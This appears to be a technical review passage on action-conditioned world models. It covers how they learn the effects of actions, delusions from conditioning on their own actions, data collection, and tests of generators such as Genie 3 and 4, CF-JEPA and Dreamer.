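*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can fit an expert's data perfectly without learning the effects of actions. Let T(z, a) be the true next state after action a in state z, and let π(z) be the action the expert takes there. A model that always predicts T(z, π(z)), whatever action it receives, makes no errors on the expert's data, but it predicts only the expert's behaviour, not the effects of actions. Tests on more recordings of the same expert would not distinguish it from a model that had learned those effects.

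Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model can learn about actions from a dataset by the information an action carries about the next state, given the current state. This quantity is 0.88 bits at the corridor junction, where 70% of walkers turn left and the two turns lead to different views. It would fall to 0.08 bits if 99% turned left, and to zero if everyone did. Bateman and colleagues prove that it limits how much knowing the action can improve a model's predictions when states and actions occur as they do in the data. A larger network does not raise this limit, though a network with suitable built-in structure might still predict correctly for actions outside the data.

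To test how well current models do this, Nam and colleagues took models trained on four standard tasks and gave them eight new tasks in the same simulated worlds. In one of the original tasks, Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. When the agent is far from the block, the expert nearly always heads towards it. In a new task called Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block. The researchers used statistical checks to confirm that the individual positions and movements are all familiar from the training data, but the combinations are rare.

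The evaluation covered five world models that work from images and three simpler predictors that receive the exact positions of everything in the scene. The predictors with exact positions still planned successfully in Avoid-T and other tasks without contact, so the image models' trouble there probably comes largely from how they encode unfamiliar scenes. In tasks that involve handling objects, even the predictors with exact positions performed poorly. When the block had to end up on the target but facing the opposite way, their errors on short predictions were 70 to 476 times as large as in Push-T. These ratios exaggerate the failure somewhat because the Push-T errors were tiny, but planning also became less successful in the contact tasks.

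To test whether the models were ignoring actions, Nam and colleagues held the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with others, and measured how much the prediction changed. It changed least where the expert's behaviour was most predictable, for example on the approach to the block in Push-T, or near the gap between the rooms in a navigation task. This fits the explanation, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't necessarily mean the prediction is wrong. Next to a narrow gap, some movements have less effect because a wall blocks them.

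They propose a remedy in theory but have not built a model that uses it. It relies on the fact that most effects depend on only a few things. For example, where a gripper goes in free space depends on its position and the command, not on where the block is. A model that had learned this would need examples of each command at each gripper position, but would not need them repeated with the block in every place. It could then predict what happens when the gripper moves away from the block, even if no expert had done that.

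To predict the effects of actions it never chose, a model has to learn what each effect depends on, and it can predict expert data accurately without learning this. It also has to learn when those dependencies change. For example, a block's position starts to matter as soon as the gripper touches it. Many rules of the visual apparatus are the same in every room, so a model shouldn't need footage of every room to learn them.

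Developers have a more immediate remedy when the data contain rare actions but not enough of them. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* describes giving each training example a weight of

ν(a | x) / π(a | x),

where π(a | x) is the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in scene x, and ν(a | x) is the probability under a policy that picks actions evenly. If one driver in a hundred turns right at a junction, each right turn gets 99 times the weight of a left turn. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) also considers generating more predictions for each candidate action, but this only averages out random variation and leaves any systematic error in place.

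Reweighting can't supply examples of an action that nobody took, and it doesn't remove confounding. In the braking example, it would make the 260 clips with braking count for as much as the 740 without, but a hazard would still appear in 69% of the braking clips.

### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

A model like WHAM predicts a player's next controller input as well as the next frame. If developers let it act by sampling from these predictions, it may treat its own actions as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls the resulting errors delusions.

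In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, and a model learns from watching. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is in box 1. When the model has to choose without information about where the prize is, it picks each box with probability one half, because the expert picked each equally often. But if it picks box 1, it makes the same inference from its own choice and assigns probability one to finding the prize there, although the true probability is one half.

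The arithmetic is the same as in the braking example, with the location of the prize as the hidden factor. Ortega and colleagues nevertheless distinguish delusions from the usual problem of confounded observations. The model in their example could contain everything it needs, including how the expert's choice depends on the prize, and still go wrong by conditioning on its own choice. The correct update for a hidden factor θ, after an action a and an observation o, is

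P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

Ordinary conditioning includes an extra factor, P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would take that action if θ were true. This factor is informative when the expert acts, but it must be left out when the model acts. As Ortega and colleagues write, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

A delusion can reinforce itself. Suppose a model trained on the dashboard footage drives the car, deciding several times a second whether to brake. With nothing in view, it brakes with probability 0.26, the average in its data. After it brakes once, its estimated probability of a hazard rises from 20% to 69%, so it brakes again with probability 0.65. After a second braking, the estimate is 95%. A single random braking could therefore stop the car on an empty road. If the model treated its own braking as an intervention, its estimate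 would stay at 20% until the camera showed something.

This difficulty disappears when the observations reveal the hidden factor, as when the boxes are made of glass. A system that keeps its policy separate from its world model also doesn't face the difficulty in the same way, because it doesn't use the probability of its own action as evidence. But its world model may still have learned a confounded relation from somebody else's data.

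Ortega and colleagues compare their remedy to the brain's copy of a motor command, which may be why people can't tickle themselves. But a model needs information about whether a movement is evidence about the world, not just that it took place. Most action-conditioned models have the same input for a driver's braking, which is such evidence, and a user's key press, which usually isn't.

### What choosing adds

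A model may not need to choose actions to learn what they do, because training is a calculation on frames and actions. If two networks start with the same weights and process the same records in the same order, with the same random numbers, they end up identical, whoever chose the actions. Choosing actions can therefore affect what a network learns only by changing which records exist.

One well-known experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of agents on Atari games. The active agent played and learned from its own experience. The passive agent had the same design but different starting weights, and it learned from the same experience without choosing any actions. When the researchers let the passive agents play, most did far worse than their active partners. The researchers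 modelled this "tandem" setup on a 1963 experiment in which one kitten walked around and another rode along.

These agents learned values, which are estimates of how much reward will follow each action, rather than learning to predict frames. This matters because they calculate part of their training target from their own estimates, including estimates for actions that are rare in the data. If the active agent overrates a move, it will soon try the move and discover the error. The passive agent may overrate a different move that its partner has no reason to try, so the error persists. A frame predictor's target is always a real frame, so its errors don't feed into its own training in this way.

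The tandem result still bears on world models, because it shows that coverage depends on which actions an agent favours. Both agents had the same data, which covered the moves the active agent favoured but not necessarily those the passive agent came to favour. Ostrovski and colleagues found that replacing some of the data with the passive agent's own experience reduced the gap. A similar problem arises when a planner uses a world model to look for good actions. The planner will tend to choose any action whose results the model wrongly predicts to be good, and recordings of other agents may contain few examples of that action.

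An obvious response is to collect data where the model is weak. An early example is Plan2Explore, from *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar et al., 2020). It trains several networks to predict the code for the next observation. Their predictions tend to differ more where they have had little data. The agent uses its world model to plan a route to places where the predictions are likely to differ, goes there, and trains on what it finds.

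Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, compared this kind of curiosity with other ways of collecting data. They first trained a model similar to Dreamer 4 on 200 simulated tasks. To detect whether a model ignores actions, they shuffled the actions among clips and divided the resulting prediction error by the error with the correct actions. A ratio close to 1 means the model predicts almost as well with the wrong actions as with the right ones. Drawing training examples evenly from all the tasks, instead of favouring those with the most footage, raised the ratio by 0.29 on average without any new data.

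The researchers then adapted the model to ten new tasks, using 50 recorded episodes of each, and varied who or what chose the actions. To collect the curiosity data, the program simulated several courses of action and carried out the one for which it estimated the model's predictions to be least reliable. The planning score runs from 0 to 1.

| Who or what chose the actions | Error ratio with shuffled actions | Planning score |
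|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no action) | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Chance | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity, based on the model's own weaknesses | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policies | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| People playing | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 2.34 | 0.390 |

The results suggest that a model can learn the effects of actions it didn't choose. Training on human play produced a model that responded more to actions and planned slightly better than training on curiosity data, though curiosity data did much better than random actions. The planning scores come from only three attempts per task, so the small differences may not mean much.

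The good result for expert data is compatible with what Nam and colleagues found, because Hansen and Wang tested planning on the same tasks that the experts had performed, whereas Nam and colleagues changed the goal. Hansen and Wang note that their planning test mostly measures accuracy in the narrow range of situations that matter for a task.

Bateman and colleagues obtained stronger results for actively chosen data. Their method looks for actions whose results would reveal which action was taken, in situations that the existing data cover poorly. In a simulated version of Push-T, they began with about 3,000 expert episodes and added 500 collected by the method. On runs by a weak imitator of the expert, the resulting model predicted the position of the robot's pusher as well as a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes. On a harder test with longer predictions, it did considerably better,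 scoring 0.485 compared with 0.275. But the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes was better at predicting where the block went when the agent was pushing it away from its goal.

Two further experiments by Bateman and colleagues come close to separating the choice of actions from the data it produces. In the first, they took the 500 episodes collected to complement the original expert data and added them to a different set of 3,000 episodes, in which the agent made mistakes and recovered from them. A model trained on the combination scored 36% higher than one trained on the recovery data alone, on a measure covering both the pusher and the block, even though the recovery data had played no part in selecting the added episodes. In the second, the method chose all 500 episodes based only on the original data. This worked about 10% better on the same measure than updating the choices after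 every 100 episodes, so the benefit didn't depend on updating them as the model learned.

In a small world of four rooms, random actions were the best source of data when episodes could begin anywhere. When every episode began in the same place, the agent still acted at random but in a narrower range of situations, and random actions did much worse.

All of this evidence comes from simulations, where collecting 500 unusual episodes is easy and breaks nothing. On a real robot or a real street, the most practical way to record a rare but informative action may be for the system that needs the data to perform the action itself. Choosing its own actions also gives the system some protection against confounding, because if it sees only what its world model sees, it can't act on information the model lacks.

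A robot's own log does not automatically have that protection. If the robot's policy responds to touch but its video model receives only camera images, the log will be confounded in the same way as the driver's. If the robot repeats one efficient routine all day, its log will contain as little information about other actions as an expert's does. O'Regan and Noë's engineers could learn what their levers did because they tried them in varied ways without knowing what the screens would show. A second crew would learn the same relations from a complete recording of those trials, but it is unclear whether they would have mastered the vessel or could only predict its behavior.

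## What do tests show these models have learned?

Most tests of world models compare the frames a model generates with what the action should have produced. Others examine the model's internal representation of a scene, because a model can generate convincing frames without keeping track of what is in them.

### Does the picture obey the action?

The easiest check is to change the action and see how much the picture changes, as Nam and colleagues did with models trained on expert data. This catches a model that ignores its action input, but a model that turned the view left whenever the user pressed right would pass. Comparing the frames with real footage of the same action would catch that mistake, but for most scenes and movements no such footage exists.

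Without it, a tester can estimate the camera's movement from the generated frames and compare it with the requested movement. Qian and colleagues report camera errors of one to three degrees for Matrix-Game 3.5, measured between the requested path and the generated one. A tester who scores a model this way counts the requested movement as correct even when it should fail. If a user walks into a wall, the view should stop, but a model that glides through the wall will get the better score. A game or simulator avoids both problems because the tester can return it to the same state and try every key in turn.

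The picture must also change at the right moment. When Google opened a prototype based on Genie 3 to subscribers in January 2026, it warned that characters could be slow to respond to the controls. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) reports that Google also lists delayed camera control among the faults of Genie 4. Users could still learn how key presses change the view if the delay were constant, but an intermittent delay makes that link less regular. A score for picture quality would not measure this problem.

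Google's posts about Genie 3 and Genie 4 are announcements rather than test reports, but they describe the controls and some limitations. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) introduced a model that generates a scene from a text description and lets the user move through it at 24 frames per second. The user can also type in events, such as a change of weather or a new character arriving. Parker-Holder and Fruchter acknowledge that the agent moving through the scene does not necessarily perform these events itself, and that it can perform only a limited range of actions directly. Genie 3 could therefore be tested mostly on the contingencies of moving and looking around. The model has no output for touch, so it cannot capture the softness of a sponge.

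Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), users control it with the keyboard and with text prompts that take effect immediately. They can type instructions to move the camera, which a separate Gemini model adapts to the scene. Typed instructions may create a looser contingency between action and camera movement than key presses do, because the same words could produce different movements in different scenes.

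Genie 4 also generates sound, such as leaves crunching underfoot in Google DeepMind's example. The crunch depends on walking, so it is an auditory contingency, though the company says the accuracy of the sound still needs work. An obvious test would be whether a noise reaches the other ear first after the player turns round. O'Regan and Noë use a rule of this kind to distinguish hearing from seeing.

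### How long does a place last?

If a user looks at a door, turns 90 degrees to the right, and then turns back, the door should look the same, provided nothing in the scene has moved. This is a demanding test because the door was missing from the frames in between. A tester can compare the frames before and after, but should choose a scene with distinctive details. A plain corridor wall will match its earlier appearance even if the model has retained no information about it and generated a new one.

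Parker-Holder and Fruchter show three frames from a session at a ruined Greek temple, at the start, after 20 seconds and after 40 seconds. The trees to the left of the building stay the same throughout, even though they go in and out of view. They call this consistency emergent because the model builds the scene frame by frame, without an explicit three-dimensional representation. The temple is better evidence than Matrix-Game 3.5 that a network has learned what should reappear when the view turns back, because in Matrix-Game 3.5 the engineers' code works out where stored patches belong in the picture. However, the temple is a single example chosen by the developer.

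Press accounts disagree about how long Genie 3's scenes last. The Decoder reported that they stay consistent for multiple minutes. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that Genie 4's limit is two minutes, double its predecessor's, which implies one minute for Genie 3. Google has published figures of about one minute and of multiple minutes, but they measure different things.

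| Model and date of the figure | Duration | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Genie 3, August 2025 | Several minutes | How long a scene stays largely consistent |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | About one minute | How far back the visual memory reaches |
| Genie 3 in the public prototype, January 2026 | 60 seconds | Longest session |
| Genie 3 in the public prototype, November 2026 | Three minutes | Longest session |
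| Genie 4, November 2026 | About one minute | Longest continuous session |

The Decoder's figure matches what Parker-Holder and Fruchter claimed for consistency. Google DeepMind at first described Genie 4 as supporting a few minutes of continuous interaction. But Mynavi News reports that the official figure was about one minute when Google opened the model to subscribers on 18 November 2026, so people who want longer sessions have to use Genie 3. The one-minute figure probably comes from the memory limit or the prototype's session cap.

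How long the memory lasts matters most for the sensorimotor question. A scene can look coherent for several minutes even if a place changes slightly each time the user returns to it. If someone takes 90 seconds to walk round a building, a model with one minute of memory may give it a different front door. According to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, Genie 3 also recalls changes caused by particular interactions for up to a minute. For example, a chair the user knocked over should still be on the floor if they look back within that time.

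In Genie 4, objects and visual details drift more noticeably in long sessions, after several complicated edits, and when the user navigates through the scene. Drift during navigation is a serious problem on the sensorimotor theory, because perceivers find out what an object is like by moving around. If the object changes as the user walks around it, the views don't belong to one shape.

### What happens out of view

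Some things in a generated world should keep changing while they are out of view. If a user turns away from a train that is leaving a station, the train should be gone when they turn back. Liu and colleagues observe that in several models with moving objects, the world evolves only inside the field of view, so a place may be in the wrong state when the user returns to it. They mention one system, LiveWorld, that also simulates what is out of sight. O'Regan and Noë's missile could change course to recover a plane that had left its sights, but in a model that loses or freezes whatever leaves the frame, no change of course would bring back the same plane in the right place.

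Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Programmable World Model* that the problem comes from training, because a loss on pixels rewards plausible-looking frames but does not explicitly require a model to keep a persistent record of what exists. The model may represent characters, their properties and the results of past events only implicitly, with nothing to keep them consistent when they are hidden or the session runs long. Adding a memory for earlier frames helps with appearance, but developers still train that memory to produce good pictures, not to preserve facts.

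The argument shows that pixel training doesn't guarantee a persistent state, not that it can't produce one. If the training footage includes someone looking away from a red door and back, a model that doesn't retain the colour will have a higher loss, provided its history is long enough to include the earlier view of the door. Genie 3's trees suggest that a frame generator can learn some of this. The argument is stronger for facts that footage seldom reveals again, such as which of two strangers in a crowd is carrying the key, because failing to retain them would barely increase the loss.

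The proposed remedy is to keep the record of the scene outside the network. A language model writes a small program that lists the characters and objects in a scene, gives each a position and properties such as health, and sets the rules, such as that a shot reduces the target's health. A simple game engine runs the program, representing each character or object as a three-dimensional box and updating the box even when the camera isn't pointing at it. A video model then draws the scene, guided by the boxes as seen from the camera's position.

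Part of this guidance solves the problem of the beetle on the blank wall. The engine gives the video model a label for each object's movement in the world: forward, backward, left, right, up, down or static. A parked car keeps the label "static" even while the camera pans past it. The engine therefore separates an object's own movement from movement caused by the camera, and the network only has to learn to render the result.

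To test the system, Huang and colleagues built CombatStateBench, a benchmark of 50 short combat scenes. An AI agent plays out each scene with boxes, and a program checks that the result is consistent, for example that a character who dies stays dead. Each video model then generates the scene from its first frame. A separate AI model, without access to the boxes, counts the living characters in eight generated frames per scene. For each of 50 deaths, it also checks whether the victim looks dead in three later frames.

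| System | Image quality | Correct number of living characters | Deaths shown correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmable World Model | 67.6% | 94% | 98% |
| LingBot-World-V2 | 67.5% | 41% | 8% |
| YUME | 64.1% | 32% | 58% |

The first two systems differ little in image quality, but one shows nearly every death and the other almost none. A benchmark that scored only image quality would not have detected this difference.

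The comparison is much less informative about what the rival networks have learned. They have no input for boxes, so Huang and colleagues signaled each death by changing the text prompt, whereas their own system received every character's position in every frame. Some characters also start outside the camera's view, so a model that begins from the first frame has no picture of them. The prompts also describe characters' deaths, not movements of the viewer's body. The low scores show that a text prompt is a poor way to control individual characters, but they don't show whether the same models would keep track of a character after the camera turns.

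### A code shaped by actions

Models that predict codes without generating images need other tests. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) aimed to train a code that respects sensorimotor contingencies, citing O'Regan and Noë for the idea. They used recorded frames and actions and did not need to know what policy had produced the recordings. Like the video generators, their model never chose an action during training.

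The model consists of three networks. An encoder turns each frame into a code, z. A forward network predicts the next code from the current code and the action. An inverse network receives the codes before and after an action and estimates what the action was. Training minimises

L = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖² + λ‖âₜ − aₜ‖²,

averaged over the recordings. The hats mark predictions, so the first term is the forward loss and the second is the inverse loss. The number λ sets how much the inverse loss counts.

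The inverse loss is meant to prevent collapse, a known failure in which a model that predicts its own codes gives every frame the same code. Suppose half the actions are a step of +1 and half are a step of −1. If every frame has the same code, the inverse network can do no better than guess the average, 0, and its squared error is always 1. To reduce the error, the encoder has to preserve some information about the step.

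Ivashkov and colleagues first tried this on a white square with one coloured dot. Each action moves the dot a certain distance horizontally and vertically. The code had 64 numbers, but nearly all its variation lay along two directions. When they plotted the codes for a grid of dot positions along those directions, they got a nearly square grid, even though they hadn't given the model the dot's coordinates.

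The code also nearly had the property that Caselles-Dupré and colleagues asked for, in which changes to the code match changes to the world. The forward network had learned to treat each action as a fixed shift of the code, wherever the dot was. Ivashkov and colleagues prove that a model with exactly this property also gets sequences right, because predicting two actions one after the other gives the same code as predicting their combination. Such a model would pass the test with the door, since a turn to the right and an equal turn to the left combine into no turn at all. The dot model had the property only approximately, but its predictions stayed close to the true codes over five steps.

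In a further test, a second dot moved at random, and no action controlled it. The code still varied along only two directions, and the model had dropped the random dot. Including that dot would not have reduced the inverse loss, because its position carries no information about the action, and would have increased the forward loss, because its next position is unpredictable. In a version with two independent dots, a pair that moved together, and a random dot, the code varied along six directions, matching the six numbers in each action.

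The dot model separates what it can control from what it can't, as O'Regan and Noë expected of their imagined network, but it keeps only what the actions control. A perceiver also has to notice things it can't control, such as an approaching monster. Ivashkov and colleagues accept that their code may lack information some tasks need, but regard this as a feature. The actions in the dot world also move an object, not the eye. If they moved a camera, the random dot would shift in the picture with every pan and so be part of the contingencies. We therefore can't infer from this result whether such a model would drop the beetle.

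### What the code contains

Researchers often test what a code contains by training a probe, which is a simple formula or small network, to predict a fact about the scene from the code. Ivashkov and colleagues trained larger versions of their model on four simulated tasks: walking between two rooms, moving a two-jointed arm, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot gripper. They froze each model and tested how well a linear probe could recover the true positions and angles. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

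They compared three versions. The rival version, which they adapted from LeWorldModel, has the same encoder and forward network, but instead of an inverse loss it uses a term called SIGReg, which prevents collapse by spreading the codes out in a bell-shaped cloud. The forward-only version has neither SIGReg nor an inverse loss.

| What the probe reads | Sensorimotor model | Rival with SIGReg | Forward loss only |
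|---|---|---|---|
| Walker's position | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.832 |
| Joint angles of the arm | 0.946 | 0.999 | 0.647 |
| Pusher's position | 0.993 | 0.954 | 0.293 |
| Block's position | 0.946 | 0.973 | 0.352 |
| Block's orientation | 0.664 | 0.931 | 0.202 |
| Cube's position | 0.998 | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Gripper's opening | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.269 |

The sensorimotor model did well on most of these, but much worse than the other model on the orientation of the block. Using a small network as the probe narrowed the gap, with the sensorimotor model scoring 0.882 and the other 0.987. The gap probably arises because a push can usually be inferred from the pusher's movement alone, so the inverse loss does little to make the encoder record which way the block is facing. The loss favours information about the agent's own body over information about the things it acts on. This is a drawback for a model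 of perception, since the way a block turns when pushed is the kind of contingency that belongs to an object.

All three versions had the same recordings and received the same actions as input, but the forward-only version's code represented the scene poorly. An action input alone was therefore not enough to produce a good representation in these experiments. This finding, however, is about models that predict their own codes, which can collapse by giving every frame the same code. A video generator has to reproduce the next frame, so collapsing this way would leave it with a high loss. The rival's scores also show that a model can represent the scene well without the inverse loss, as long as something else prevents collapse.

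### From a good code to a reached goal

A stricter test is whether a planner can use the model to control something, because errors in the model's predictions can make the planner fail. Ivashkov and colleagues gave the planner pictures of the current scene and the goal. The planner tried 300 action sequences in the model, kept the 30 whose predicted final code was closest to the goal's, and generated new sequences similar to those. After 30 rounds, it carried out the best plan in the simulator.

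On the cube task, the planner reached the goal in 84% of trials with the sensorimotor model and 59% with the rival model. On the other three tasks, the two models did about equally well, and far better than the forward-only version. When the researchers set goals further ahead, the sensorimotor model still did well on the cube and two-room tasks, but both models got worse at pushing the block.

This test only loosely closes the loop between acting and observing. Each plan covers 25 small actions, and the planner carries out all of them before it observes the scene again. It is allowed 50 actions in total, so it makes at most two plans and has one chance to correct itself. With this schedule, it can succeed using a model that predicts well over a short stretch.

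The size of the advantage on the cube is also uncertain. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) lists the results that each team published for its own model. LeWorldModel's published score on the cube is 74%, which would reduce the gap from 25 points to 10. On the arm and the block, its published scores are 86% and 96%, well above the sensorimotor model's 66% and 83%. One reason for these differences may be that Ivashkov and colleagues gave every model a single frame of history, whereas the original LeWorldModel used three on the block and cube tasks. They also had to tune λ for each task. A value of 0.1 worked best for the two rooms but made the arm model collapse.

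Byrd and colleagues also tested whether the inverse loss still filters out distractions in scenes more complex than two dots, by adding two coloured rectangles along the edges of the picture. The sensorimotor model still worked on three of the four tasks, but its success rate on the arm task fell to 10%. LeWorldModel did worse on all four. As the number of rectangles grew, the sensorimotor model's success rate fell from 86% to 27% on the block task and from 98% to 46% on the two-room task.

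Their own model, CF-JEPA, divides the code into two parts. The forward network predicts the first part from the action, and a separate network predicts the second part without it. An inverse loss encourages information about the action in the first part, and an opposing loss penalises it in the second. This division resembles the distinction between reafference and exafference. The model reached 48% with the arm and two rectangles. With the larger number of rectangles, it still reached 57% on the block task and 82% in the two rooms. A decoder trained to draw pictures from the arm-task codes could draw the arm from the first, controllable part of CF-JEPA's code, but not from the other two models' codes.

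The dot world results therefore overstate what the inverse loss can do alone. The results for CF-JEPA suggest that a model handles things it can't control better when part of its representation is set aside for them than when training merely discourages it from encoding them. But the planner uses only the controllable part, so the tests do not show how much information the other part holds about the rest of the scene.

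### Training with and without actions

Training the same model on the same footage, with and without actions, would show what the actions contribute. Ivashkov and colleagues came close to this with a small triangle that drifts and rotates at random. The triangle moved the same way in every version of the experiment, and only the action input differed. The model received no actions in one version, the change in position in another, and the change in both position and angle in a third. After training, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a decoder to draw what each code contained.

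With no actions, the code collapsed and the decoder drew the same average smear for every frame. When only position counted as an action, the decoder drew a round blob in the right place, because the code kept the position and discarded the angle. When rotation counted too, the decoder drew a sharp triangle pointing the right way. Ivashkov and colleagues conclude that the model "sees" the same object differently depending on what it can control.

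The first step of this comparison, from no actions to two kinds, adds both an action input and protection against collapse, since the inverse network has nothing to estimate without actions. The step from two kinds of action to three is easier to interpret because both versions have a forward and an inverse loss and neither collapses. It shows that labelling a change as an action can determine whether the code records it. But because rotation enters both the forward network's input and the inverse loss, the comparison can't show through which of them the label has its effect.

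Other studies isolate different things.

| Study | What differed between versions | What limits the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atari network (Oh and colleagues) | Whether the network received the joystick moves | The test was on predicted frames, not on the code |
| Moving circle (Painter and colleagues) | Whether training used actions | The networks also had different designs and losses |
| Sensor positions (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz) | Whether and when the surroundings moved | Every version received the motor states |
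| Minecraft (Hafner and colleagues) | How much of the video had action labels | The test was on predicted frames, not on the code |
| Triangle (Ivashkov and colleagues) | Which movements counted as actions | Removing all actions also removed the inverse loss |

Together, the studies of frames give the best evidence that action labels matter for predicting what a movement will do. The evidence about codes is weaker, because a model might have learned where things are from the actions or simply because its loss stopped its code from collapsing. Training the SIGReg model with and without the action input could separate these explanations, since its protection against collapse does not depend on actions. If the probes found positions and angles equally well in both versions, the actions would link movements to changes in the scene but would not be needed to represent it.

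## What changes when the model is part of an agent that acts?

An interactive generator on its own takes the place of an agent's surroundings, because it receives actions and returns observations. When someone plays GameNGen, the model takes in key presses and produces pictures. The player, who sees the pictures and presses the keys, is the agent.

### The generator's place in the loop

Zhu describes the exchange between an agent and its environment with three probability distributions. At time t the environment is in a state sₜ, which the agent cannot observe directly. The agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ, given its task g and its history hₜ of observations and actions:

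oₜ ~ p(· | sₜ)

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ, g)

sₜ₊₁ ~ p(· | sₜ, aₜ)

(The sign ~ means that the quantity on the left is drawn at random from the distribution on the right.) The policy π belongs to the agent, and both distributions marked p belong to the environment. An interactive generator replaces the two environment distributions. It has no access to a hidden state, so it draws the next frame based on its stored frames and actions. Most generators have no component that could serve as π. WHAM could choose actions itself, but during play the user chooses them.

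The generator also gets little input from outside itself. Once generated frames have filled GameNGen's short history, the player's key presses are the model's only outside input.

One could object that this is only how people use generators, and that a generator could receive a real camera stream instead. Suppose someone walks through a town wearing a head-mounted camera and a device that logs their movements, and the generator receives each real frame as it arrives. The network would not need to change, because it was trained on real histories. Its predictions would now be about an actual street, and a program could compare each one with the frame that followed to separate image shifts caused by the walker's own steps from those caused by a passing cyclist.

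This answers the complaint that the generator is cut off from the world. It doesn't make the generator an agent, because the walker takes the same route whatever the generator predicts. The predictions would affect the route only if something turned them into movements.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports an experiment that made Cosmos part of an agent. Cosmos is a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video with no record of actions. The researchers trained it further on recordings of a robot arm that included the arm's actions, then connected it to a real arm, a camera and a search program. The search program tried 80 possible movements in the generator, compared the predicted results with a picture of the goal, and refined its choice ten times. The arm carried out the chosen movement, the camera supplied a new frame, and the search began again. The arm reached a target position in 80%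 of trials but never managed to pick up a cup, and the search took four minutes for each movement.

The objection is partly right, because a generator's weights don't restrict it to simulating the environment. The same kind of network can serve an agent if a planner uses it to choose actions and the agent observes the results through a camera.

### How Dreamer uses its last action to read the next frame

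Dreamer's world model is part of the agent by design. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version of Dreamer, which has three neural networks. The world model predicts the outcomes of actions, the actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation.

At each moment, the agent goes through four steps:

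1. It updates a running summary of its experience, hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), from the previous summary, the code for the previous frame and the action it has just taken.
2. It predicts the code for the next frame from the summary alone: ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ). The frame has not arrived yet.
3. The frame xₜ arrives, and an encoder computes the actual code from both the frame and the summary: zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ).
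4. The actor chooses the next action, aₜ ~ π(aₜ | hₜ, zₜ).

(Here h is a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the history, whereas Zhu uses h for the complete history.) In the third step, the agent uses the frame to correct its expectation, discarding ẑₜ and continuing with zₜ. The expectation still has an influence, because the encoder receives hₜ as well as the frame, and hₜ depends on the last action. The same picture can therefore get a different code depending on what the agent has just done.

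The training loss has three parts:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p])

L_rep = max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

The prediction loss, L_pred, is low when the summary and the code are enough to recover the frame xₜ, the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues, cₜ, so the code has to contain information about the frame. KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, here the distribution q over codes after the frame has arrived and the distribution p predicted before it. The symbol sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The dynamics loss therefore trains the prediction p to move towards q, and the representation loss trains the encoder to move q towards p, with a tenth of the weight. Neither loss has any effect when the distributions are less than 1 nat (about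 1.44 bits) apart, which helps keep the codes from becoming uninformative.

The beetle on the blank wall shows what the action contributes. Suppose the spot shifts to the right in the picture. If an ideal model received the action "pan left", it gave that shift a probability of 100%, so the new frame carries no information. If the action was "stay still", the model gave the shift a probability of 20%, so the same frame carries log₂(1/0.2) = 2.3 bits of information and shows that the beetle has walked. A model without actions gave the shift a probability of 45% in both cases, so the frame carries 1.15 bits either way. An agent built like Dreamer could use the difference between 0 and 2.3 bits to tell whether it moved or the beetle did.

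Dreamer's design allows its codes to carry that distinction, and the representation loss somewhat encourages it, but it is unclear whether they do. Hafner and colleagues examined the contributions of the loss terms and of various techniques for stabilising training. These tests don't isolate what the last action adds to the encoding of a frame.

### A policy trained in imagination

Dreamer's actor learns from imagined rollouts. Training picks a moment from the agent's recorded experience and continues from there without any frames. The actor chooses an action, the world model updates the summary, and the predicted code ẑ stands in for the code that the encoder would have produced. This goes on for 16 steps. The world model predicts the reward at each step, and the critic estimates what would follow after the last one. Together they give an estimated return for each step,

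Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ((1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁),

where vₜ is the critic's estimate, λ balances that estimate against the rest of the rollout, and γ = 0.997 reduces the value of later rewards, so that a reward 230 steps away counts about half as much as an immediate one. Training then makes actions more likely if their return was better than the critic expected, with a small bonus for keeping the choice varied.

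During an imagined rollout, Dreamer's world model again takes the environment's place. It receives the actor's actions and returns the results, as GameNGen does for a player. When Dreamer acts in the real game, the same network helps interpret incoming frames. It doesn't compare possible actions then, because the actor uses the current summary and code to choose an action directly. Predictions about alternative actions have already shaped the policy.

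All this happens while the agent is playing, and its new experience is added to the data the world model learns from. So if Dreamer overrates an action, trying it can reveal the error, as it could for the active agents in the tandem experiment.

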